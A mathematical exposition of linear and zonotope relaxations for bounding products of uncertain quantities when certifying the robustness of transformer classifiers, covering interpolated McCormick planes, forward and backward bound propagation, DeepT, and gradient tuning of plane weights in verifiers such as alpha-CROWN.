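Geometrically, the family is one plane turning about a hinge. $L_1$ and $L_2$ meet along the crease above the diagonal from $(l_x, u_y)$ to $(u_x, l_y)$, so every weighted average of them contains that line too. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 rotates the plane about it from $L_1$ to $L_2$, and any further rotation in either direction would push the plane through the surface at a corner. At $\lambda = 1/2$ the plane is

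$$m_y x + m_x y - m_x m_y - \frac{D}{4},$$

where $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the midpoints of the two ranges. This is the tangent plane at the centre of the rectangle, lowered by just enough to make it sound.

The interpolated planes tie on mean gap because they all coincide along the crease. A plane's average height is its height at the average point. When every part of the rectangle has equal weight, that point is the centre, which lies on the crease. With unequal weights, the average point generally moves off the crease, and then $L_1$ or $L_2$ alone has the smallest mean gap, depending on which side it moves to. There is no particular reason to expect the pairs $(x, y)$ from a real input region to fill the rectangle evenly.

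### Why the other planes can be ignored

Every valid lower plane lies on or below some interpolated plane over the entire rectangle, so planes outside the interpolated family can be ignored. Having the least mean gap would not be enough to justify this, because a plane with a larger mean gap might still be higher in the part of the rectangle that matters.

To see this, take any valid lower plane $P$ with corner gaps $g_{ll}$, $g_{lu}$, $g_{ul}$ and $g_{uu}$. The interpolated plane with weight $\lambda$ has gaps of $\lambda D$ at $(l_x, l_y)$, $(1 - \lambda) D$ at $(u_x, u_y)$, and zero at the other two corners. It is therefore at least as high as $P$ at all four corners if $\lambda D \le g_{ll}$ and $(1 - \lambda) D \le g_{uu}$, or

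$$1 - \frac{g_{uu}}{D} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{g_{ll}}{D}.$$

By the corner identity, $g_{ll} + g_{uu} \ge D$, so the left side never exceeds the right side. The left side is also at most 1 and the right side at least 0, so some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 satisfies both inequalities. The difference between two planes is affine, and an affine function that is non-negative at the corners is non-negative on the whole rectangle.

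Replacing $P$ by the right interpolated plane therefore cannot lower the minimum over any set of pairs in the rectangle, whatever other terms the verifier adds to the product. A search for the best lower plane can then adjust only $\lambda$, instead of the three coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$.

The result applies directly to a second family of lower bounds that Huang and colleagues propose, the tangent planes of a convex quadratic function that lies below $xy$. On the square $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$ the quadratic is $(x + y)^2/2 - 1$. Its tangent at the centre is the middle plane, $\lambda = 1/2$. Its tangent at $(0.5, 0.5)$ is $x + y - 1.5$, which lies 0.5 below $L_2 = x + y - 1$ everywhere. For a single product, these tangents are never tighter than the interpolated planes, and tangents taken at points away from the crease are looser.

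Upper planes behave as a mirror image. Let $h$ be the height of an upper plane above $xy$, with the same subscripts for the corners. Then

$$h_{lu} + h_{ul} = D + h_{ll} + h_{uu},$$

so the mean gap is again at least $D/4$, and exactly the planes $(1 - \lambda) U_1 + \lambda U_2$ attain it. They turn about the line above the other diagonal, from $(l_x, l_y)$ to $(u_x, u_y)$, and every valid upper plane lies on or above one of them. The verifier can choose this $\lambda$ independently of the one for the lower plane.

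### Other criteria break the tie

One attempt to break the tie borrows a rule from ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues observe that the envelope is itself a ReLU expression,

$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1).$$

Replacing the ReLU with a lower line $\alpha z$ gives $L_1 + \alpha (L_2 - L_1)$, which is the interpolated plane with $\lambda = \alpha$. Choosing a plane for a product therefore amounts to choosing the lower line for a ReLU, and one of their two methods makes this choice with the least-area rule. If the ReLU's input ranges over $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the rule sets $\alpha = 0$ when $|l| > u$ and $\alpha = 1$ when $u > |l|$.

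This rule usually determines the choice for an ordinary neuron. For a product, the argument is $L_2 - L_1 = D(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the positions of $x$ and $y$ as fractions of their ranges. It ranges from $-D$ to $D$ over the rectangle, so $|l| = u$ for every product. Liu and colleagues' formulas for $l$ and $u$ use only the interval bounds of the two factors, so they always produce this tie, which the printed rule does not cover. The rule can select a plane only if the verifier bounds $L_2 - L_1$ more tightly, for instance by tracing both factors back to the input.

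The worst gap does single out a plane. The gap of an interpolated plane is largest at a corner, where it is

$$\max(\lambda,\, 1 - \lambda)\, D.$$

The worst gap is $D$ for $L_1$ and $L_2$ and falls to $D/2$ at $\lambda = 1/2$. No valid lower plane has a smaller worst gap, because $g_{ll} + g_{uu} \ge D$, so the larger of the two is at least $D/2$. If the verifier uses the middle plane for both the lower and upper bounds, the two planes are parallel and $D/2$ apart everywhere. The distance between the published pair varies from 0 to $D$.

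A verifier may also care about the smallest value that a plane takes on the rectangle. This is the lower end of the interval it would pass on for the product if it knew nothing more about $x$ and $y$ than their ranges. Plain interval arithmetic gets that number exactly right, and a plane with the least mean gap need not:

| Lower bound | Worst gap | Minimum on $[-1, 3] \times [2, 4]$ | Minimum on $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$ |
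|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $D$ | −4 | −3 |
| Middle plane | $D/2$ | −6 | −1 |
| $L_2$ | $D$ | −10 | −3 |
| True minimum of $xy$ | | −4 | −1 |

On $[-1, 3] \times [2, 4]$, the middle plane is $3x + y - 5$. Its largest gap from the product is half that of $L_1$, but its minimum is $-6$, while $L_1$ attains the product's true minimum of $-4$. On the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the middle plane gives the better bound. It is the constant $-1$, which equals the product's true minimum, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ both have minimum $-3$.

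The signs of the factors also matter. Reversing both signs in the first rectangle puts $x$ in $[-3, 1]$ and $y$ in $[-4, -2]$. The product takes the same values, but $L_1$ and $L_2$ trade places, and the minimum of $L_1$ drops from $-4$ to $-10$. So negating all the query and key weights and biases in a transformer leaves its attention scores unchanged, but a verifier that always uses $L_1$ and $U_1$ could compute different bounds.

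Some interpolated plane always matches interval arithmetic. The interval's lower end, the smallest corner product $c$, is itself a valid lower plane with $a = b = 0$, so some interpolated plane lies on or above it everywhere. The weights that work are the ones between 0 and 1 that satisfy

$$1 - \frac{u_x u_y - c}{D} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{l_x l_y - c}{D}.$$

No fixed $\lambda$ meets this condition on all rectangles. On $[-1, 3] \times [2, 4]$ any $\lambda$ up to $1/4$ meets it, and on the square only $\lambda = 1/2$ does. If both factors are always positive, the smallest corner product is $l_x l_y$ and only $L_1$ qualifies. If both are always negative, only $L_2$ qualifies.

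The lower and upper planes of the published pair can differ in how tightly they bound the product's range. On $[-1, 3] \times [2, 4]$, the upper plane $U_1$ reaches 14, although the product never exceeds 12. Both $U_2$ and the middle upper plane, $3x + y - 1$, have a maximum of 12. The published pair therefore gives the interval $[-4, 14]$, whose lower end is exact but whose upper end is 2 too high.

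The verifier has to bound the margin, so a tight interval for the product is not enough. Huang and colleagues point out that the verifier's success depends on the error at the input where the margin is smallest. The average error over all pairs in the rectangle may have little to do with the error there. They add that finding this input directly is intractable in practice. *Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* likewise notes that the mean-gap solution is optimal for the single operation but not for the final bound.

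How far the two can diverge shows up as soon as something else depends on $x$ and $y$. Keep the rectangle $[-1, 3] \times [2, 4]$ and suppose that the next layer computes $xy - 4x - 3y$. Substituting each lower plane for the product and minimizing over the rectangle gives

$$\begin{aligned}
L_1:&\quad -2x - 4y + 2 \;\ge\; -20, \\
\text{middle plane}:&\quad -x - 2y - 5 \;\ge\; -16, \\
L_2:&\quad -12.
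\end{aligned}$$

The true minimum is $-12$, at $x = 3$, $y = 4$. $L_2$ gives exactly this value because its coefficients cancel the terms $-4x$ and $-3y$, although it gave the loosest bound for the product alone. $L_1$, whose minimum was exact for the product alone, now gives the loosest bound of the three.

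## Carrying the planes through attention and the rest of the network

After choosing a plane in $x$ and $y$, the verifier must turn it into a linear function of the input. How much the bound loosens in the process depends on the plane, the order of the substitutions and the number of layers.

### One attention score

In attention, the score between two words is the dot product of one word's query vector and the other's key vector,

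$$S = \sum_h q_h k_h.$$

To bound the dot product $\sum_h q_h k_h$, Shi and colleagues first bound each product $q_h k_h$ by a plane $a_h q_h + b_h k_h + c_h$, built from the ranges of $q_h$ and $k_h$. They then use the sign rule to replace $q_h$ and $k_h$ with their lower or upper linear functions of the input. Finally, they add the results over $h$.

Take a score with two products and an input $s$ in $[-1, 1]$, and suppose that the earlier layers have produced

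$$s + 2 \le q_1 \le s + 3, \qquad s - 1 \le k_1 \le s, \qquad q_2 = s + 1, \qquad k_2 = 3 - s.$$

So $q_1$ lies in $[1, 4]$ and $k_1$ in $[-2, 1]$, and the lower plane $L_1$ for their product is $-2q_1 + k_1 + 2$. The coefficient of $q_1$ is negative, which calls for its upper function, while $k_1$ takes its lower one:

$$q_1 k_1 \ge -2(s + 3) + (s - 1) + 2 = -s - 5.$$

For the second product, $q_2$ lies in $[0, 2]$ and $k_2$ in $[2, 4]$, so $L_1 = 2q_2 = 2s + 2$. Adding the two gives

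$$S \ge s - 3 \ge -4.$$

No better bound is possible from this information, because the score can equal $-4$ at $s = -1$, with $q_1 = 2$ and $k_1 = -2$. Minimizing the two linear functions separately would give a weaker bound of $-6 + 0 = -6$, since one is lowest at $s = 1$ and the other at $s = -1$. Interval arithmetic gives $-8$.

After the softmax, Shi and colleagues treat the layer's output, $\sum_j w_j v_j$, as another dot product, this time of attention weights and values. If a weight $w$ lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$ and a value $v$ in $[-1, 3]$, their pair of planes is

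$$L_1 = -w + 0.2v + 0.2, \qquad U_1 = 3w + 0.2v - 0.6.$$

Both planes have slope 0.2 in $v$, the smallest weight the value can receive. If the weight on the unperturbed sentence is 0.4, the planes understate the value's effect on the output by half, and the gap between them must be wide enough to include the rest. The middle planes would have slope 0.4.

Bounding the products one at a time also ignores that a word's attention weights add up to 1. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) uses this constraint to tighten the softmax bounds when extending this kind of verifier to Vision Transformers that read text in images.

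### Forward and backward through attention

The calculation above works forward through the network. It bounds every quantity below and above by linear functions of the input, and computes each layer's functions from those of the previous layer. CROWN instead starts from the quantity to be bounded and substitutes backward.

The backward order usually gives tighter bounds because coefficients can cancel before the verifier substitutes any bounds. Suppose that a hidden value $h$ satisfies $s \le h \le s + 1$, that the next layer computes $a = 2h$ and $b = h$, and that the margin is $a - b$. A forward verifier combines the separate bounds $a \ge 2s$ and $b \le s + 1$ to get $a - b \ge s - 1$. A backward verifier simplifies $a - b$ to $h$ and gets $a - b \ge s$.

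In general, when a forward verifier passes its bounds through a linear layer with weights $W$, it multiplies the difference between the upper and lower slopes by $|W|$. Backward substitution multiplies by $W$ itself, whose positive and negative entries can offset each other. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason why backward bounds tend to be tighter. (Their printed recursion for a complete layer cannot be right, since it starts from a difference of zero and would keep it at zero forever. The step through the linear layer is correct.)

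But attention makes the backward order computationally demanding. In a feed-forward layer, the output for one word depends only on that word's vector. After an attention layer, it depends on the vectors of all $n$ words, so a backward pass needs a separate coefficient matrix for every pair of words. A transformer with $m$ sub-layers also needs these matrices for every pair of sub-layers, on the order of $m^2 n^2$ in total. The forward order needs only about $mn$ matrices, since it expresses everything directly in terms of the perturbed words. The size of each matrix grows with the number of perturbed words, so the forward order takes little computation as long as few words vary.

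Shi and colleagues combined forward and backward propagation. They propagate forward inside each attention layer and store the resulting linear functions of the input. To bound any later value, they substitute backward through the feed-forward parts to the nearest attention layer, then use its stored functions to express the bound in terms of the input. No backward pass crosses an attention layer, so the number of matrices falls to the order of $m^2 n$.

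They compared the three schemes on models with a quarter of the usual hidden sizes, since the fully backward version was too costly for the larger ones. One word's embedding could move within a Euclidean ball, and the table gives the average certified radius and the computation time on one GPU:

| Dataset | Forward only | Backward only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.599 in 12.4 s | 0.947 in 140.4 s | 0.946 in 26.0 s |
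| SST | 0.366 in 12.6 s | 0.439 in 178.8 s | 0.439 in 24.3 s |

The combined scheme gave almost exactly the same radii as the fully backward one in between a fifth and a seventh of the time. Using forward propagation throughout halved the time again, but reduced the radius by over a third on Yelp and about a sixth on SST. The pattern was the same for the other two norms.

Even so, the products remain the most time-consuming operation. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Faith*, profiled a transformer verifier on sentences of 8 and 20 words and found that dot products took about 45% of the time. They attribute this to both factors being uncertain. They reorganized the computation for GPUs, which made it 2.6 times faster on average.

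### Equal planes, unequal proofs

The interpolated planes all have the same mean gap, but they can lead to different results at the output. Let both factors equal the input, $x = y = t$ with $t$ in $[0, 1]$, and let the margin be

$$m = xy - t.$$

The true margin is $t^2 - t$, and its minimum is $-1/4$, at $t = 1/2$. The rectangle is the unit square, so $L_1 = 0$, $L_2 = x + y - 1$, and the middle plane is $(x + y - 1)/2$. Substituting $x = y = t$ gives

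$$\begin{aligned}
L_1:&\quad m \ge -t \ge -1, \\
L_2:&\quad m \ge (2t - 1) - t = t - 1 \ge -1, \\
\text{middle plane}:&\quad m \ge (t - \tfrac12) - t = -\tfrac12.
\end{aligned}$$

If we add 0.6 to the margin, its true minimum becomes 0.35. The middle plane then gives a lower bound of 0.1, which is positive and so certifies the prediction. $L_1$ and $L_2$ both give $-0.4$, so neither can certify it.

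The middle plane gives a better bound because its slope along $x = y = t$ is 1, which cancels the $-t$ in the margin. $L_1$ has slope 0 there and $L_2$ has slope 2, so either one leaves a term in $t$, and the verifier has to take the worst case of that term over the whole range of $t$. For a general weight $\lambda$ the bound is $-\max(\lambda, 1 - \lambda)$, which is largest at $\lambda = 1/2$, so no other interpolated plane does as well. By the result of the previous section, neither does any other plane that is valid on the square.

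That still leaves a loss of $1/4$, which has a different cause. On the square, the smallest value of $xy - (x + y)/2$ is $-1/2$, at the corners $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Those pairs never occur when $x = y$, but a plane that is valid over the whole square has to allow for them. Even the two-plane envelope gives only $-1/2$. A verifier that recognizes the product as $t^2$ can use the tangent at $t = 1/2$, which is $t - 1/4$, and then

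$$m \ge (t - \tfrac14) - t = -\tfrac14,$$

which is exact. So of the total loss of $3/4$ with $L_1$, a better slope recovers $1/2$ and knowledge of the dependence between the factors recovers the other $1/4$.

Averaging the gap only over the pairs that occur would not have helped. Along the diagonal, $L_1$, $L_2$ and the middle plane all have a mean gap of $1/3$, because the average point of the diagonal is still the centre of the square.

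Nor is the middle plane always the right choice, since a different multiple of $t$ in the margin changes the ranking:

| Margin | $L_1$ | Middle plane | $L_2$ | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | 0 | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| $xy - t$ | −1 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/4 |
| $xy - 2t$ | −2 | −3/2 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the three planes is the best one in some row. A verifier that fixes the plane from the ranges of $x$ and $y$ alone cannot determine which row applies. Later methods improve on this by tuning the planes to the margin.

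### What the first transformer verifier could certify

Shi and colleagues trained their sentiment classifiers from scratch, some on Yelp reviews and others on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences and phrases labeled by sentiment. The models correctly classified about 91.5% of the Yelp test examples and 83 to 84% of those from SST. Shi and colleagues left out BERT and other large pretrained models because they were too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

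For the Yelp radii given earlier, every coordinate of one word's embedding could move independently. With Euclidean perturbations, and again with ten sentences and a search of the vocabulary for the upper bound, the averages were:

| Dataset, layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Upper bound from search | Linear bounds as share of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
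| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

For one layer, the linear bounds are fairly good, certifying about half of the upper bound on Yelp and over two thirds on SST. The true share is at least this high, since the search only tries real words and can miss a closer point that flips the prediction. With three layers, the Yelp figure falls to 7%, and it was 2% when Shi and colleagues instead limited the sum of the absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ norm).

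Interval arithmetic gave the same radius for all three norms because it uses only the range of each coordinate, which is $\pm\epsilon$ whether the perturbation region is a box or a smaller ball inside it.

Shi and colleagues also perturbed two words at once, in sentences of at most 16 words. Average radii on Yelp were 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 for one, two and three layers. There are too many word pairs to repeat the vocabulary search, so it is hard to say how much of this decline comes from loose bounds.

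Even a loose certified radius can help show which words a model relies on, because if a prediction depends heavily on a word, that word's radius should be small. SST labels individual words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), so Shi and colleagues compared the radii with how far each word's label is from neutral. Over 100 sentences, the word with the smallest radius was on average 0.57 from neutral, and the word with the largest only 0.01. Ranking the words by gradient size gave 0.47 and 0.40, a much weaker separation. They ran this test on a one-layer model, where the bounds are tightest.

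Liu and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat these planes as the state-of-the-art baseline. Their experiments also include TinyBERT, a small pretrained model.

### Why the radius shrinks with depth

The upper bounds in the table barely change with depth, so there is no sign that the deeper models are much easier to fool. Most of the decline probably comes from the verifier.

Part of the reason is that the first layer has few products to relax. With one perturbed word in a sentence of 32, only that word's query, key and value vary. In its scores with the other 31 words, every product has one fixed factor, so $D = 0$ and the planes are exact. Only its score with itself needs a relaxation, which involves 64 products per attention head. When the layer multiplies attention weights by values, every word's weights can vary but only one value vector does, which adds $32 \times 64 = 2{,}048$ products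 per head. The four heads together have 8,448 products with two varying factors.

After the first layer, every word's vector depends on the perturbed word, so all 524,288 products in the second layer can be uncertain, about 62 times as many as in the first.

The products also get harder to bound, because loose bounds in one layer enlarge the rectangles in the next. Let $a = xy - t$ be the quantity from the example above, and let $b$ be a copy of it that depends on a second, independent input. Both lie in $[-1/4, 0]$, so a later layer that multiplies them has a rectangle with area $1/16$. A verifier that uses $L_1$ can only bound them to $[-1, 0]$, which gives a rectangle with area 1. Each range is 4 times too wide, so the gaps of the McCormick planes for $ab$ are 16 times too large.

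The error grows in later layers. The true range of $ab$ is $[0, 1/16]$, but the verifier can at best conclude that it is $[0, 1]$, which is 16 times too wide. If a third layer multiplies two such products, its rectangle is 256 times too large. Using the middle plane in the first layer reduces these factors to 4 and 16, so a modest improvement early in the network can greatly reduce the error at the end.

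The same squaring helps the verifier when perturbations are small, so the search for the certified radius can usually find an $\epsilon$ at which the planes are nearly exact. By contrast, each layer multiplies the excess width of interval bounds by roughly the same factor however small $\epsilon$ is. On Yelp, going from one layer to three reduced the certified radius by a factor of about 7 with linear bounds and more than 400,000 with intervals.

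Multiplication is not the only culprit, though, since every extra layer also brings more exponentials, reciprocals and ReLUs.

### Multiplying zonotopes

A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise symbols,

$$x = m_x + \sum_i a_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \in [-1, 1].$$

The range of $x$ is $m_x \pm r_x$, where $r_x = \sum_i |a_i|$. Linear layers recombine the coefficients exactly, and quantities that share a symbol stay linked. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes to verify feed-forward, convolutional and residual networks with common activation functions. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to attention in a verifier called DeepT, which required a rule for multiplying two uncertain quantities.

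The basic rule is to expand both factors around their centres:

$$xy = m_y x + m_x y - m_x m_y + (x - m_x)(y - m_y).$$

Every term except the last is linear. The last term is at most $r_x r_y$ in absolute value, which equals $D/4$ because $r_x$ and $r_y$ are half the widths of the two ranges. The zonotope replaces this term with $(D/4)\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh noise symbol. So $xy$ lies between two parallel planes with slope $m_y$ in $x$ and $m_x$ in $y$, which are the middle planes. On the example $xy - t$, the basic zonotope product gives $-1/2$.

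If a later layer subtracts the product from itself, the two copies of the fresh symbol $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ cancel and the result is exactly zero. Forward linear bounds would leave a gap because they keep separate lower and upper functions. Zonotopes thus run forward but keep some of the cancellation that linear bounds get only from backward substitution. Their drawback is that the list of symbols grows.

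There are cheaper and more careful ways to handle the same product. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, give the expansion above for dot products, for a richer kind of zonotope, and also a less precise version with fewer noise symbols. The second version keeps the symbols of the first factor and replaces the other factor's deviation from its centre by a range. (In the first version, the printed lower limit for the quadratic term has the wrong sign. For ordinary zonotopes, a second sign slip, in how the limit is applied, cancels it.)

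In the other direction, a verifier can look inside the quadratic term. In the example, $x = y = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon$, so the term is $\varepsilon^2/4$. A square is never negative, so the term lies in $[0, 1/4]$ instead of $[-1/4, 1/4]$. That is enough to recover the exact bound:

| Treatment of the product | Lower bound on $xy$ | Lower bound on $xy - t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one factor's deviation by its range | $t/2 - 1/2$ | −1 |
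| Bound the quadratic term by $\pm D/4$ | $t - 1/2$ | −1/2 |
| Use $\varepsilon^2 \ge 0$ | $t - 1/4$ | −1/4 |

With many symbols, the careful version multiplies out the quadratic terms of the whole dot product and adds up the coefficients of each pair $\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j$ before bounding the result. For example, if $s_1$ and $s_2$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, each factor of $(s_1 + s_2)(s_1 - s_2)$ lies in $[-2, 2]$, so the basic rule puts the product between $-4$ and $4$. Multiplying out cancels the mixed terms and leaves $s_1^2 - s_2^2$, which gives the exact range, $[-1, 1]$.

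The careful version is never looser than the basic rule, but it takes far more computation. If one word with 256 coordinates is perturbed, there are 256 symbols at the first layer. Computing the pairwise coefficients for an attention score with 64 products then takes $64 \times 256^2$ multiplications, or about 4.2 million. Given the half-widths, the basic rule needs 64. Later layers have more symbols, and the number of multiplications in the careful version grows with the square of the number of symbols.

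Bonaert and colleagues also changed the noise symbols, so that their "multi-norm" zonotopes handle $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations directly. Independent symbols describe a box, which fits a Euclidean ball poorly. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

They report average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. They also certified long sentences against an attacker who can replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The verifiers being compared use different rules for the softmax as well as for products, so the factor of 28 does not measure the effect of the multiplication rule alone.

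This need not conflict with Shao and colleagues, who describe the bounds that CROWN uses as more precise than zonotopes, since neither method is tighter on every product. A zonotope has to use the same slopes above and below, while linear bound propagation can choose its two planes independently. For the margin $xy$ with $x = y = t$, the plane $L_1$ gives the exact minimum of 0, while even the careful zonotope product gives only $-1/4$. For the margin $xy - t$, the zonotope product gives the tighter bound.

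## Tuning the planes to the property being proved

The interpolated planes differ only in the weight $\lambda$, and a program can differentiate the lower bound on the margin with respect to $\lambda$. The verifier can therefore train the weights, much as one trains a network, instead of fixing them in advance. *Fast and Complete* had already done this for ReLU networks by training the slope of each neuron's lower line.

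The verifier gives each product one weight for its lower plane and another for its upper plane. It propagates the planes through the network to get a lower bound on the margin, then differentiates that bound with respect to all the weights. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that raises the bound and repeats the process until the bound is positive, which completes the proof.

A transformer layer with 524,288 uncertain products, like the one counted in the previous section, has more than a million of these weights. But automatic differentiation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, and Liu and colleagues use PyTorch's standard tools for this.

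The previous section's margin $m = xy - t + 0.6$, with $x = y = t$ and $t$ in $[0, 1]$, is small enough to follow by hand. With weight $\lambda$, the lower plane gives

$$m \ge \lambda(2t - 1) - t + 0.6 \ge 0.6 - \max(\lambda,\, 1 - \lambda).$$

Start from $L_1$, so $\lambda = 0$, with a step size of 0.2 that shrinks by 2% after every step:

| Steps taken | $\lambda$ | Input where the bound is lowest | Bound on the margin |
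|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $t = 1$ | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | $t = 1$ | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.396 | $t = 1$ | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.588 | $t = 0$ | 0.012 |

After three steps the bound is positive, and the search stops before reaching the best weight, $\lambda = 1/2$. With a constant step of 0.2 instead of a shrinking one, the weight would alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, and the bound would be 0 at both. *Bound Options*, the documentation of the widely used linear bound propagation library auto_LiRPA, lists the same decay factor of 0.98 as a default, along with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.5.

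The derivative is the value of $L_2 - L_1$ at the input where the bound is currently lowest. At $t = 1$, $L_2$ is higher than $L_1$ by 1, so increasing $\lambda$ raises the bound. Each step turns the plane about its hinge, raising it at the current worst input and lowering it on the other side.

Every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid plane, so every bound computed during the search is sound, even if the search goes badly. The optimizer affects only how tight the bound is. A verifier can therefore accept values of $\lambda$ from an unverified optimizer, as long as the final propagation is correct. TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, takes this approach to per-neuron parameters in its *α-CROWN configuration*. Lean stores the parameters and the resulting bounds, and a separate optimizer may tune the parameters before Lean replays the certificate.

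### What one tuned plane can reach

For a single product with fixed ranges, carrying one well-chosen plane loses nothing compared with carrying both. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are affine functions of the input $s$, that $s$ ranges over a box or ball $S$, and that the margin is $xy + g(s)$ with $g$ affine. Write $L_1(s)$ and $L_2(s)$ for the two lower planes after substituting $x$ and $y$. A linear-programming solver that keeps both planes computes

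$$\min_{s \in S}\, \big[\, g(s) + \max(L_1(s), L_2(s)) \,\big],$$

and a verifier with one plane and the best possible weight computes

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1}\; \min_{s \in S}\, \big[\, g(s) + (1 - \lambda) L_1(s) + \lambda L_2(s) \,\big].$$

For a fixed $s$, the largest weighted average of two numbers is the larger number. The solver's value is therefore

$$\min_{s \in S}\; \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1}\, \big[\, g(s) + (1 - \lambda) L_1(s) + \lambda L_2(s) \,\big],$$

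which differs from the verifier's only in the order of the minimum and the maximum. The bracket is affine in $s$ when $\lambda$ is fixed and affine in $\lambda$ when $s$ is fixed, and both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets. By the minimax theorem, the order then makes no difference.

For the margin $xy - t$ from the previous section, both values are $-1/2$, so tuning recovers only the part of the loss that came from the slope.

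The proof also works for a sum of products with one weight per product, since the bracket stays affine in all the weights jointly. For an attention score with 64 products, 64 well-chosen weights therefore give the same bound as the maximum of all $2^{64}$ planes. The proof still works if earlier layers only place $x$ and $y$ between fixed linear functions of the input, because one can minimize over $x$ and $y$ along with $s$. In all these cases, the search for good weights is easy because the bound is a minimum of functions that are affine in the weights. It is therefore concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

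The equality, however, holds for only one margin at a time. The solver's two planes work for any $g$, but the best $\lambda$ depends on $g$, so each rival class generally needs different weights, as does each intermediate quantity that the verifier has to bound.

### Why deeper networks leave only a local search

When products feed into other products, their weights multiply. Say that the network computes $z = xy$ and then multiplies $z$ by another quantity $v$. The lower plane for $zv$ has slope $l_v + \lambda_2(u_v - l_v)$ in $z$. If that slope is positive, the verifier replaces $z$ by $(1 - \lambda_1)L_1 + \lambda_1 L_2$, and the result contains the term

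$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2\, (u_v - l_v)(L_2 - L_1).$$

With such a term, the bound is in general no longer jointly concave in the two weights, so gradient steps can end at a point that is not the global optimum.

The gradient can also vanish. If $l_v = 0$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, the slope in $z$ is zero, so changing $\lambda_1$ has no effect. This nearly happens in attention when $v$ is an attention weight whose lower bound is close to zero. $L_1$ then multiplies the value by nearly zero, so the products in earlier layers get almost no gradient.

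Moving ranges cause a different problem. The rectangle for a later product depends on the bounds from earlier layers, and those depend on the earlier weights. In the previous section, replacing $L_1$ by the middle plane in the first layer halved both sides of a later rectangle. That changes the later $L_1$ and $L_2$ themselves, so the search is no longer solving one fixed linear program. (A verifier can at least avoid losing ground. Every interval it has computed is sound, so it can keep the tightest one found so far.)

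Huang and colleagues therefore use two objectives. They minimize the total width of the intervals in a layer to tighten the rectangles, and maximize the lower bound on the margin to prove robustness. The first objective is a compromise because one set of weights has to suit every entry of the layer and both ends of each interval.

### One family, several parameterizations

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* presents GenBaB, which includes adding interpolated product planes to the verifier α,β-CROWN. Kern and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as the winner of the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2025. The verifier could already tune its relaxations of some activation functions, but not of products. GenBaB adds two weights per product, and the optimizer tunes them together with the existing parameters.

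Liu and colleagues tune the same planes in their ReLU form, where the weights are the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines. Their method, o-BuFFeT, uses Adam to minimize $\log(1 + e^{-\underline{m}})$, where $\underline{m}$ is the lower bound on the margin. This function falls whenever $\underline{m}$ rises, so minimizing it gives the same best weights as maximizing $\underline{m}$ directly and changes only the size of the gradient.

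An optimizer also needs some way to keep each weight between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

and let the optimizer change $\theta$ freely. They start from $\theta = -4$, which is $\lambda \approx 0.018$, so their search begins almost exactly at the fixed planes $L_1$ and $U_1$. The formula has a side effect there. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ contains the factor $\lambda(1 - \lambda)$, which is about 14 times smaller at this starting point than at $\lambda = 1/2$. With plain gradient descent, the weights start off slowly.

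Kern and colleagues use the same function for the slopes of lines that bound activation functions. When they tuned the slopes directly, the loss jumped after the first step at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1. Many slopes give a line that is looser than some other line over the whole interval, so they first had to compute the range of useful slopes for every neuron. Products don't require this step, because the useful weights run from 0 to 1 on every rectangle.

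### Tangents to a quadratic

Huang and colleagues' second family starts from a curved bound. Among all convex quadratic functions that lie below $xy$ on the rectangle, they prove that one has the smallest mean gap, namely

$$Q = xy + \frac{r_y}{2r_x}(x - m_x)^2 + \frac{r_x}{2r_y}(y - m_y)^2 - r_x r_y,$$

where $m_x$, $m_y$ are the midpoints of the ranges and $r_x$, $r_y$ their half-widths. Its mean gap is $\tfrac23 r_x r_y$, or $D/6$. This is between the $D/4$ of the best planes and the $D/12$ of the two-plane envelope. Linear bound propagation can't carry a quadratic, so the verifier replaces it by a tangent plane and tunes the point of contact.

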